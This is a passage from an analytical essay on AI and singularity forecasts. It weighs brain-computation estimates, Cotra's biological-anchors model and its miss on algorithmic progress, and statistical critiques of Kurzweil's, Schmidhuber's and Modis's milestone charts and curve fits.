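| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Functional | Image-recognition networks and the visual cortex | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
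| Limit | Minimum energy for erasing information, at the brain's 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons and inside supercomputers | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

The table has two estimates scaled up from the retina, and their ranges don't overlap. Carlsmith points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement and adapts to changes in lighting. Networks trained to predict its output need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, but some of that computation may be unnecessary.

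Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, the level of Dettmers's estimate, below 10 percent. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and a machine might need less. He compared the problem to working out how many bricks could do the job of the steel in the only existing bridge. That many bricks would be enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

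### From a brain to a training run

Carlsmith's estimate doesn't include training. One image-recognition network he cites uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture, but its developers used a billion times as much to train it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), his colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the computation needed to train a machine with far broader abilities. She wanted to predict when "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the approach is appealing because, if computation is the main bottleneck, a forecaster can track something measurable.

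Cotra's main formula is:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>α</sup>

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per second when it works at human speed. *P* is its number of parameters, and *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. *H*, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience make up one example. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that learns to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for months.

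To estimate *F*, Cotra took 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s as the central figure for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. She then used the usual ratio of operations to parameters to estimate *P* at about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, a little below the number of synapses in the brain.

If such a model needs 10<sup>15</sup> examples, about three per parameter, then training with a horizon of one second takes 10<sup>16</sup> × 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. With a horizon of 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about four months, it takes 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. Cotra's median estimates for this kind of model span about the same range, and she called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

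She combined short-, medium- and long-horizon versions of this calculation with three other guesses. The first sets the number of parameters by the amount of information in the human genome. The second starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over 30 years at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and adjusts it upward. The third adds up the computation performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons evolved, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

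To estimate a date, Cotra projected how fast computation would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount required. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* summarizes the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### Does a machine need the brain's resources?

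In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized all biology-based forecasts from *Mind Children* onward. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no help in estimating the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply 20 watts to a computer. The computation a machine needs depends on how well its designers understand the problem, which a biological figure doesn't measure.

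The reply is that computation, unlike electric power, has a known connection with what a network learns. Cotra's formula also uses the brain only to guess how large a capable network would be, and takes the amount of training data from experiments on artificial networks, so it doesn't assume that machines copy the brain. Carlsmith's argument gives the brain an even smaller role, as evidence that a certain amount of computation is enough to do what the brain does.

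Yudkowsky answered that too, arguing that if the brain-based figure is only an amount that would be enough, researchers will probably find a cheaper method before they can afford that amount, so the forecast date is too late. This is a good argument about the direction of the error, but it doesn't provide another date. Alexander's 2022 essay reports that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030 in a bet, though not entirely seriously.

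Today's models support part of Yudkowsky's case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and performs about two operations with each, or 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. At 50 tokens per second, roughly ten times human reading speed, it uses 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. That is half the lower end of Carlsmith's range and 1/2,000 of Cotra's *F*. The comparison covers only some of the brain's work, because the model doesn't have to move a body or interpret what two eyes see. But it does show that writing and reasoning about text don't require as much computation per second as the brain is estimated to perform.

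Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. That is ten times as much as a brain performs in 30 years at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts leave out training computation, and Cotra was right to make it central.

### What went wrong with Cotra's date

In 2026 Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up but that a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible. The main error was in effective compute, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold.

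Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. That amount had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had risen by about 68 percent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30 percent a year, because researchers can't directly measure their progress toward it as they can on a single test. The actual rate was about 200 percent a year. Alexander explains that efficiency rises much faster on hard, new tasks than on a task as easy as AlexNet's. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

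A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It starts from about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and keeps growth constant.

| Training FLOP required | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>31</sup> | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10<sup>35</sup> | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10<sup>38</sup> | 2047 | 2035 |

Cotra's median was later than any of these dates, partly because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to even larger requirements. At the faster rate, a ten-million-fold difference in the requirement changes the date by only seven years. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained earlier that the elaborate model really depended on one or two growth rates. He mainly meant Moore's law, but he also pointed out that little evidence supported the figure for algorithms.

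John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030 for human-level machines. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method works, because 2030 matches current expectations. But those expectations are also forecasts, and many of the people who made them have looked at the same growth in computation. The real test of the corrected model is whether human-level machines arrive around 2030.

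Alexander also rules out a horizon of seconds because models could already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon, *H*, measures how much experience one training example requires, whereas the tests he cites measure how long a person would need for the task. Language models learn mostly from next-token prediction, which has a very short horizon, and then from practice on problems. Many can now finish software tasks that take people a day or more, which suggests that long tasks don't require equally long training examples.

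Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. The break with past trends that Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened, since no new approach has replaced neural networks trained on large amounts of data. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because current methods worked sooner than expected or because someone found better ones, and the first possibility now looks likely. Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040 by 2022.

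### The forecasts in December 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast was close. In October 2022 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, for $1,599, or about $860 in 1997 money. It performs about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second on 32-bit numbers, nearly Moravec's target of 10<sup>14</sup>. But he meant a general-purpose computer that could run any program at that speed, and an ordinary desktop processor still runs at about 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second (a million MIPS), a hundredth of his target.

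Kurzweil's higher figure, 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for $1,000 in 2023, has not come true. Nvidia's RTX 5090, from 2025, costs $1,999 and performs about 3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 4-bit numbers, if half the weights are zero and the chip can skip them. Even by this generous count, $1,000 buys less than a tenth of the speed he predicted. Larger chips do reach that speed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists Nvidia's newest data-center processor at about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, again for 4-bit numbers and skipped zeros. The processor draws about 2,000 watts, a hundred times as much as a brain.

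| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Was the reasoning right? |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: the brain's power in cheap machines in the 2020s | Roughly met by graphics cards, missed by ordinary processors | Right that hardware held AI back; the estimate of the brain remains untested |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Still open, and much more plausible than it seemed in 2005 | Right about growth, wrong that the software would come largely from reverse-engineering the brain |
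| Goodfellow and colleagues: the human neuron count in the 2050s | On or ahead of schedule | Right about size, which proved a poor guide to ability |
| Cotra: even odds of transformative AI by 2052 | Probably too late | Right to focus on training; wrong about algorithms |

No AI system yet matches people at everything, and robots lag well behind software. But AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, and the AI Futures Project, in its update of November 2026, expects machines to be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. If that happens, Kurzweil's date will have been more accurate than Cotra's, although she explains where the ability comes from much better than he does. He expected detailed brain scans to supply the software, but they contributed very little to language models.

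Transformative AI arriving early also wouldn't be enough to refute Cotra's forecast, because she gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031. The measured growth rate is stronger evidence against her date, because it differed greatly from the rate she assumed and is already available.

### Did better hardware make learning possible?

Moravec's best defense comes from the history of AI and doesn't depend on the retina. When he began work in the early 1970s, his adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were far too slow. As computing got cheaper between 1960 and 1990, AI researchers moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations, so they had about 1 MIPS throughout. Moravec blamed much of the field's slow progress on this.

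Later events mostly support him. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the learning algorithms then reaching human performance on complex tasks were nearly identical to those that had struggled with toy problems in the 1980s. Researchers had made deep networks easier to train, but the largest change was in the computers and data available. At a million operations per second, training GPT-3 would have taken about 10 billion years. Even the fastest supercomputer of 1997, at about a trillion operations per second, would have needed 10,000 years, so nobody could have discovered what such a network can do by experimenting on the machines available then.

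The economist Robin Hanson raised the best objection in 1998. He noted that Moravec's examples, such as chess and image analysis, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because the work needed so much computing power. Those researchers worked on problems that seemed to require more knowledge, which a faster processor doesn't supply. Moravec answered that under the conditions of the time, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", though he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got enormously powerful machines.

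Machine learning has weakened Hanson's distinction. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, and Carlsmith makes a similar point. A language model gets its knowledge from trillions of words of text, which faster hardware lets it process. These models needed the internet as well as cheaper chips, because without it a large network would have had too little digital text to learn from.

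Hanson also asked whether AI would advance faster if a few researchers had all the computers. Moravec considered 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS workstation, and assumed that computing costs halve every year. Each researcher would then have 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the same budget paid for only ten researchers with supercomputers, each would have that much by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time. AI companies have since avoided this choice by raising enough money for both large research teams and enormous computers.

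In Alexander's figures, available computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient, so a chart of hardware alone would have left out almost half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, even with a perfect estimate of the brain. The two contributions are hard to separate, though, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments.

Moravec's least accurate assumption was that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. In 1998 he thought that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Yet in the same chapter he predicted that large computers at a factory would learn from big training sets, and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller robots. Copying makes an expensive training run worthwhile because millions of people can use the same model,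 so AI companies didn't wait for the $1,000 computer on his chart.

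## Do charts of historical milestones show history speeding up?

Forecasts based on hardware use about a century of data on calculators and computers. Kurzweil sees that century as the latest part of an acceleration that began with the origin of life, and his main evidence is a chart of milestones. The shape of such a chart depends entirely on which events its maker chose and when they happened.

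### Kurzweil's countdown

*Countdown to Singularity* plots about twenty events on log-log axes, with the years since each event on the horizontal axis and the years until the next event on the vertical. The events range from the origin of life to the personal computer, and include the first complex cells, the sudden spread of animal body plans in the Cambrian period, mammals, primates, stone tools, agriculture, writing, printing and the telephone. Complex cells came two billion years after the origin of life, but the World Wide Web came only 14 years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line.

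Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had picked events to fit his trend. He combined fifteen lists of key events, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got a thicker line with the same slope. He then added a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had merged similar events into 28 "canonical milestones", and got the same line again.

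These checks overlap heavily. Two of the fifteen lists are by Modis. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) documents that ten of the others are among the eleven sources Modis used for his own list.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* confirms that Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes mainly from the price of computing, not from this chart. He also writes that the rate of paradigm shifts, his term for major changes in method, now doubles every decade, but that figure can't have come from the milestones either. If the rate had doubled every decade since 1900, a 14-year gap in 1980 would correspond to a gap of about 3,600 years in 1900, but the chart puts the telephone, radio and the computer within decades of one another. The chart adds the suggestion that fast growth in computing continues a very old trend, and so is likely to last.

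### How a list can produce a straight line

The 2006 blog post *Special Present Fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* explains the line without assuming that history is speeding up. In its example, someone making a list of events wants to cover a very long period but also include recent events, so that readers can find their own time on the list. On an ordinary timeline, everything since the invention of writing would be squeezed into a barely visible space at the end. The list-maker therefore uses a logarithmic timeline, the usual solution, and scatters events evenly along it.

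Let *t*<sub>i</sub> be the number of years since event *i*. Even spacing on a log scale means that log *t*<sub>i+1</sub> − log *t*<sub>i</sub> is the same for every pair of neighboring events. A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so *t*<sub>i+1</sub>/*t*<sub>i</sub> is also constant. Call this ratio *r*. It is less than 1, because the next event is always more recent. The gap between the two events is then

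*t*<sub>i</sub> − *t*<sub>i+1</sub> = (1 − *r*) × *t*<sub>i</sub>

Each gap is therefore a fixed fraction of the event's distance from today. On log-log axes, the gaps form a straight line with a slope of 1. The table shows these gaps for four events, with *r* = 0.1.

| Years since the event | Years to the next event | Gap divided by distance from today | Position on the horizontal log axis | Height on the vertical log axis |
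|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 | 4 | 3.95 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 10 | No next event yet | | 1 | |

A list with more events for each power of ten has shorter gaps, which lowers the line but leaves its slope at 1.

Suppose something important has happened every ten years for the past 10,000 years, with no acceleration. A chart of all 1,000 events would be a horizontal line, since every gap is ten years. But a writer who had room for only four events and spaced them evenly on a log timeline would pick the four in the table and draw the sloping line. If history really had sped up, those four might be the only important events, and the chart would look the same.

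The objection proves that we can't use the chart to distinguish a real acceleration from an effect of how the events were selected. It doesn't prove that history has kept a steady pace, or that any particular list-maker selected events this way. For that, the post relies on people's habit of listing recent events in more detail than older ones. According to the post, a writer in 1600 would have listed as many earthshaking events for the previous hundred years as a modern writer does for the twentieth century. The modern writer reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet separately.

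The post also tests the proportionality on Modis's milestones and finds that a straight line on ordinary axes accounts for about 70 percent of the variation in the gaps. This is weak support, because the few events that are billions of years old dominate such a fit and all of human history is squeezed into a corner.

The biological part of Kurzweil's list has its own selection effect, because many of its entries are successively narrower groups that contain our species: mammals, primates, apes, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens*. A narrower group generally arises later than the wider one it belongs to. A similar list for the horse might include mammals (about 210 million years ago), odd-toed hoofed mammals (55 million), the genus *Equus* (4 million) and the domestic horse (about 4,000 years ago). The gaps shrink from 155 million years to 51 million and then to 4 million, so a list built this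 way can seem to show acceleration even for a species that is not approaching a singularity.

An earlier post on the same blog proposed another explanation for the past two thousand years, that breakthroughs come at a steady rate of about two per century for every billion people. A world of 150 million people would then have one breakthrough every 330 years, and a world of six billion one about every eight. In that case the acceleration is real, but it comes from population growth, not from complexity building on itself. Population can't explain the gaps between events before humans existed. The blogger suspected that both explanations were partly right for recorded history but thought the data too sparse and arbitrary to separate them.

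### Extending the line toward the present

The last point on Kurzweil's chart, the personal computer, was already about 30 years old when his book came out. Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before his review and concluded that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Kurzweil replied in an email, which Washington Monthly printed, that the chart only shows that change has accelerated in the past, and he later called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". Each equal step to the right on a log time axis divides the time before the present by ten, from 100 years to 10 to 1, so the axis gets closer to today but can't extend into the future.

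This is a good answer to anyone who extends the line into the future, but Drum extended it over three decades that had already happened. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the time before the present, the rule should hold for those decades too. It plainly didn't, since nobody could name a new invention on the scale of the computer for each week of 2005. Kurzweil could reply that people need time to recognize which recent events are important, but he would then be conceding the objection that a list-maker's judgment shapes the recent end of the chart.

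Modis (2012) applied a similar test to his own milestones in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He pointed out that if their exponential trend continued, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the entire twentieth century. He thought such events were already overdue. His updated list places the internet and the sequencing of the human genome in the 1990s and includes only one later milestone, the emergence of AI, which he dates to 2023.

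Defenders can avoid Drum's result by measuring time back from a future date instead of from today. Korotayev does this with Modis's older list and finds that 2029 gives the best fit. His formula puts milestones about 12 years apart in 2005, which is much more believable than a week. But this adds a number to the formula that the analyst can adjust to fit the most recent gaps.

### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's answer

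In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly generalized from Drum's drawing, arguing that a milestone chart suggests a singularity near whatever date it is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have suggested a singularity in 1800. A chart drawn when radio was invented, or when the first cities appeared, would have suggested one at that time. Switching to a linear time axis doesn't remove the effect, because the apparent takeoff moves with the end of the chart. Kelly expects charts drawn in 3006 to show a singularity just ahead too.

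Kurzweil answers that smooth growth can still reach levels that transform ordinary life. He is right about anything people can count, such as computers connected to the internet. A growth curve could have looked steep in Franklin's day without reaching such levels.

That answer is hard to apply to milestones, because the chart has no such quantity. Its vertical axis shows only the time between one event and the next. Kurzweil would have to name a gap short enough to be transformative, such as one shorter than the time people need to learn a new occupation. Franklin's chart, with gaps of many decades, would then differ in an important way from a modern one, with gaps of a few years. But this comparison depends on the most recent gaps, which are the most likely to reflect what a modern writer finds memorable.

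### Schmidhuber's historian of 1525

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, produced his own series of milestones and then gave one of the best reasons to distrust it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counts back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. The first event is 512 lifetimes before 2040, and each later event is half as far from 2040 as the one before it.

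| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Events that Schmidhuber assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilizations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Book printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
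| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, ocean voyages, printing in Europe, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

The next dates are 2020 and 2030, followed by infinitely many more before 2040. In a follow-up paper, Schmidhuber (2006) expected many computers to have more raw computing power than a human brain by about 2020. A forecast that doesn't specify the event is hard to get wrong, because something important happens around almost any year. In 2020, for example, OpenAI released GPT-3, which looks like a success for the series.

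The past dates were also easy to match. Schmidhuber allows each one an error of about 10 percent. Those margins cover 29 percent of a log timeline, so an event unrelated to the series has a 29 percent chance of falling within one. A historian who considers five unrelated events for each interval has an 82 percent chance of finding at least one that fits. Several rows of the table have five or more candidates.

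Schmidhuber warns readers about his motives. He was born in 1963, would very much like to see the convergence, and doesn't expect to live long past 2040, so he may have noticed the patterns he wanted to find. He then imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had come to Europe in about 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, to 12 years, then 6, then 3, and so on, they would add up to 96 years, and history would converge in 1540.

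This example also weakens Kurzweil's defense that fifteen lists agree. Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries. If people remember recent events in more detail, all fifteen will share that bias, and averaging their lists won't remove it.

Schmidhuber suggests that both individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length as they go further back. The events of 160 to 320 years ago would get about as much space in history books as those of 320 to 640 years ago. Fewer of the older events would be remembered, and the gaps between them would be proportional to their age. The mathematics is the same as for the blog post's evenly filled timeline, but no writer has to choose a log scale.

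He also considers a faster kind of forgetting, in which the memory for everything older than a certain age is inversely proportional to that age. The gaps between events would then grow with the square of the age, and the line on a log-log chart would be twice as steep. The actual lists have slopes close to 1, so they fit only his first rule.

### Do people forget the most important events?

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepts much of this argument, granting that fading memory alone would be enough to produce the pattern in his milestones. He recalls being told that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and wonders whether people a thousand years from now will know what either was.

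He replies that a handful of the most important milestones over 700,000 years are likely to be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten an event that important. He adds that people usually recognize such events at once, as they did with the internet and AI.

Modis is probably right that nobody will forget fire or agriculture, but old events can also drop off a list by being merged into a single entry. "Domestication of fire" covers a development that may have taken tens of thousands of years and included many separate discoveries, while the transistor and the internet are listed separately though they are only 45 years apart.

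His method makes this merging more likely. He collected 128 events from Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, ChatGPT and other sources, sorted them into time bins that get wider toward the past, and turned each cluster of events into one milestone. Two events 50 years apart can fall into separate bins if they are recent, but would almost certainly share one if they happened 100,000 years ago. The bins have roughly equal widths on a log scale, so the procedure favors milestones that are evenly spaced on that scale, regardless of what the events were.

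The second reply is stronger, because written records since the Renaissance are plentiful. With the dates from Modis's earlier list and 2023 for AI, the gaps between the six milestones are about 315, 125, 50, 45 and 28 years. The gaps shrink, but there are only five, and they count as acceleration only if the milestones are about equally important. If future historians treat the transistor, the internet and AI as parts of one computer revolution that began around 1950, the last two gaps disappear, and more than 70 years have passed since the last milestone.

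### Two lists with no shared sources

Korotayev offers the best evidence that milestone charts reflect something real. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" at about the same time as Modis compiled his, and neither knew of the other's work. Panov used 30 works, most of them Russian, and none were among the Western sources Modis used.

Korotayev turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length, so that a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones per year. He then fitted both lists with the formula

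milestones per year = *C* / (years before the singularity date)<sup>β</sup>

For Modis's list, *C* was 2.05 and β was 1.003. For Panov's, they were 1.89 and 1.01. Each formula accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in its list. Korotayev at first seriously doubted how both men chose, described and dated their events, but wrote that this close agreement made him take the lists seriously.

But even spacing on a log timeline also gives a β of exactly 1, and *C* then depends on little more than the number of events. If Modis's 27 events, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, were evenly spaced on a log timeline counted back from 2029, *C* would be 1.9. For Panov's 20 events, it would be 1.6. Both values are close to the fitted ones, so two writers who spread a similar number of events over a similar period would produce similar formulas, whatever the events were.

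The 99.9 percent fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because Korotayev's dates cover more than eight powers of ten. Over that range, a formula that typically missed each gap by a factor of two would still account for about 98 percent of the variation on a log scale.

The two lists are much more alike in the spacing of their milestones than in the events they include. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. If a small number of events really stood out, two careful researchers should have agreed on more of them. The selection explanation predicts similar spacing and different events, but the same pattern would appear if important changes really had become more frequent and each man had picked a different sample of them. More lists of this kind can't settle the question, even if they are compiled independently.

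### Acceleration on an ordinary time axis

A better test is to take something people can count by the same rule in every period and plot it against calendar years. World population is the longest such series. The early figures are estimates, but they don't depend on which events a historian considers important. The table uses population figures from Modis and Schmidhuber.

| Period | Population at start and end | Average growth per year |
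|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1650 | 150 million to 700 million | 0.09% |
| 1650 to 1850 | 700 million to 1.2 billion | 0.27% |
| 1900 to 2000 | 1.6 billion to 6 billion | 1.3% |

The percentage growth rate itself rose, so growth was faster than exponential. Korotayev notes that population followed nearly the same formula as the two lists of milestones until about 1970. He takes this as a sign that the lists capture a real process, and it is better evidence for that than the lists' agreement with each other. But population growth has been slowing for half a century and no longer follows the formula.

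Kurzweil also has a test of this kind. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, he points to a chart in his book that shows how many years communication technologies, from the telephone to the cell phone, took to reach mass use, with calendar years on the horizontal axis. He defines mass use as use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. Someone still has to choose the technologies, but the threshold is the same for each, and a new technology can count against the trend if it spreads slowly.

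Computer speed per dollar grew at a rising rate during the twentieth century, but growth in the number of transistors on a chip slowed. In 1965 Gordon Moore estimated that this number doubled every year, and by 1975 he had revised his estimate to every two years.

The US economy is a useful check because it combines the effects of many inventions. For much of the twentieth century, its inflation-adjusted output grew exponentially, at a roughly constant percentage rate rather than a rising one. Modis found in 2012 that growth had already fallen below that path, even though computers had become millions of times faster.

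## Which curve does growing complexity follow?

Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves can all fit the same early data, but their later values differ greatly. Modis fits a logistic curve to his milestones and concludes that change is about to slow down. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fits an older version of the same list with a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2029.

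### Three curves from one starting point

In the formulas below, *X* is the growing quantity, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Growth per unit of time | Formula | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *aX* | *X* = *X*₀e<sup>*at*</sup> | Grows forever, always finite |
| Logistic | *aX*(1 − *X*/*M*) | *X* = *M*/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>) | Levels off at the ceiling *M* |
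| Hyperbolic | *X*²/*C* | *X* = *C*/(*t*\* − *t*) | Becomes infinite at the date *t*\* |

The percentage growth rate falls as *X* approaches its ceiling on the logistic curve, but rises in proportion to *X* on the hyperbola. All three quantities in the next table start at 1 and at first grow by 10 percent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
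|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | Infinite |
| 20 | 5.1 | 7.4 | |
| 50 | 9.7 | 148 | |

In 2012 Modis calculated how long a logistic curve resembles an exponential one. When the logistic curve has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 11 percent higher. At 25 percent of the ceiling, it is a third higher. Errors in the data can easily hide differences of this size, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Modis put the error in such estimates at up to 75 percent in either direction.

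### Complexity as the inverse of waiting time

To fit any curve, Modis needed a number for the complexity that each milestone added. In his 2025 study, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the years until the next milestone. His reasoning is that an event matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer. Rearranged, the definition gives

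added complexity = importance / years to the next milestone

He then assumes that all his milestones are equally important and sets the importance to 1, so the added complexity is just the inverse of the waiting time.

Modis merged 128 events into 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the events, which he checked and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, two of whom suggested an extra event or two. The 14 milestones have 13 gaps between them, so he had 13 values to fit. The table shows the most recent values and his forecasts.

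| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing | 1458 | 311 | 0.0032 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.0079 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.0182 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.0227 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.0357 |
| AI | 2023 | 29 (forecast) | 0.0350 (forecast) |
| Unknown | 2052 (forecast) | 40 (forecast) | 0.0250 (forecast) |
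| Unknown | 2092 (forecast) | 71 (forecast) | 0.0140 (forecast) |

Modis gets 2052 for the next milestone because the value of 0.0350 for AI implies a wait of 1/0.0350, or about 29 years.

By this measure, the internet added 4.5 times as much complexity as the Industrial Revolution, only because the next milestone followed it sooner. An event's measured complexity therefore depends on what happens afterward. Modis had earlier expected the next milestone after the internet in 2033, which would have given the internet a value of 0.026. When he instead chose AI as that milestone and dated it to 2023, the internet's value rose to 0.036.

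### Does a good fit show that complexity has peaked?

Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of a logistic, to the 13 values. The horizontal axis is the milestone's number, from 1 to 14, rather than its date, because the gaps between milestones range from decades in recent history to hundreds of thousands of years in prehistory. The curve peaks at 13.75, between the internet (13) and AI (14), and accounts for almost all the variation in the values (R² = 0.985). Using only the 56 events that appeared at least twice in his data, he got an R² of 0.980 and a date of 2050. This result is not independent of the first, since those events are among the 128.

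None of the 13 values lies beyond the peak. Over the last ten gaps, from the spread of rock art to AI, each gap was shorter than the one before, so Modis inferred the decline from the shape of the curve he chose rather than observing it.

A curve can also get a high R² on these data just by passing near the three most recent values, which account for about three quarters of the total variation. A simple exponential, in which added complexity grows by about 60 percent with each milestone, has an R² of 0.98 on the same 13 values, even though it overstates the complexity of fire about 50-fold. This exponential puts the next milestone in about 2040, with shrinking gaps after that and infinitely many milestones by the late 2060s.

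The logistic curve fits the older milestones much better. Up to the wait that began in 1896, each wait was shorter than the one before by an average factor of about 2.4. The next two waits shrank by factors of only 1.25 and 1.6, and the logistic curve follows that change. This is evidence of slowing, but it consists of two ratios that both depend on how Modis dated the last few clusters. If he had dated AI to 2012, the year of AlexNet, the internet's value would be 0.059, far above the highest point on his curve.

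Modis's figures are inconsistent about whether the peak has passed. He writes that AI will add slightly more complexity than the internet did, but he gives AI a value of 0.0350 and the internet 0.0357. Putting his printed constants into the formula for the fitted curve gives AI a value of 0.038 and puts the next milestone in 2049. That date differs from his by only three years, but the change moves AI from below the internet to above it.

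Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect complexity to peak. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024; first appeared in 2022) compares the world to a cup of coffee with cream. The cup is easy to describe before the two mix, with cream on top and coffee below, and again when they have mixed completely. It is most complex in between, while the cream forms swirls. Entropy, or disorder, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls as entropy approaches its maximum.

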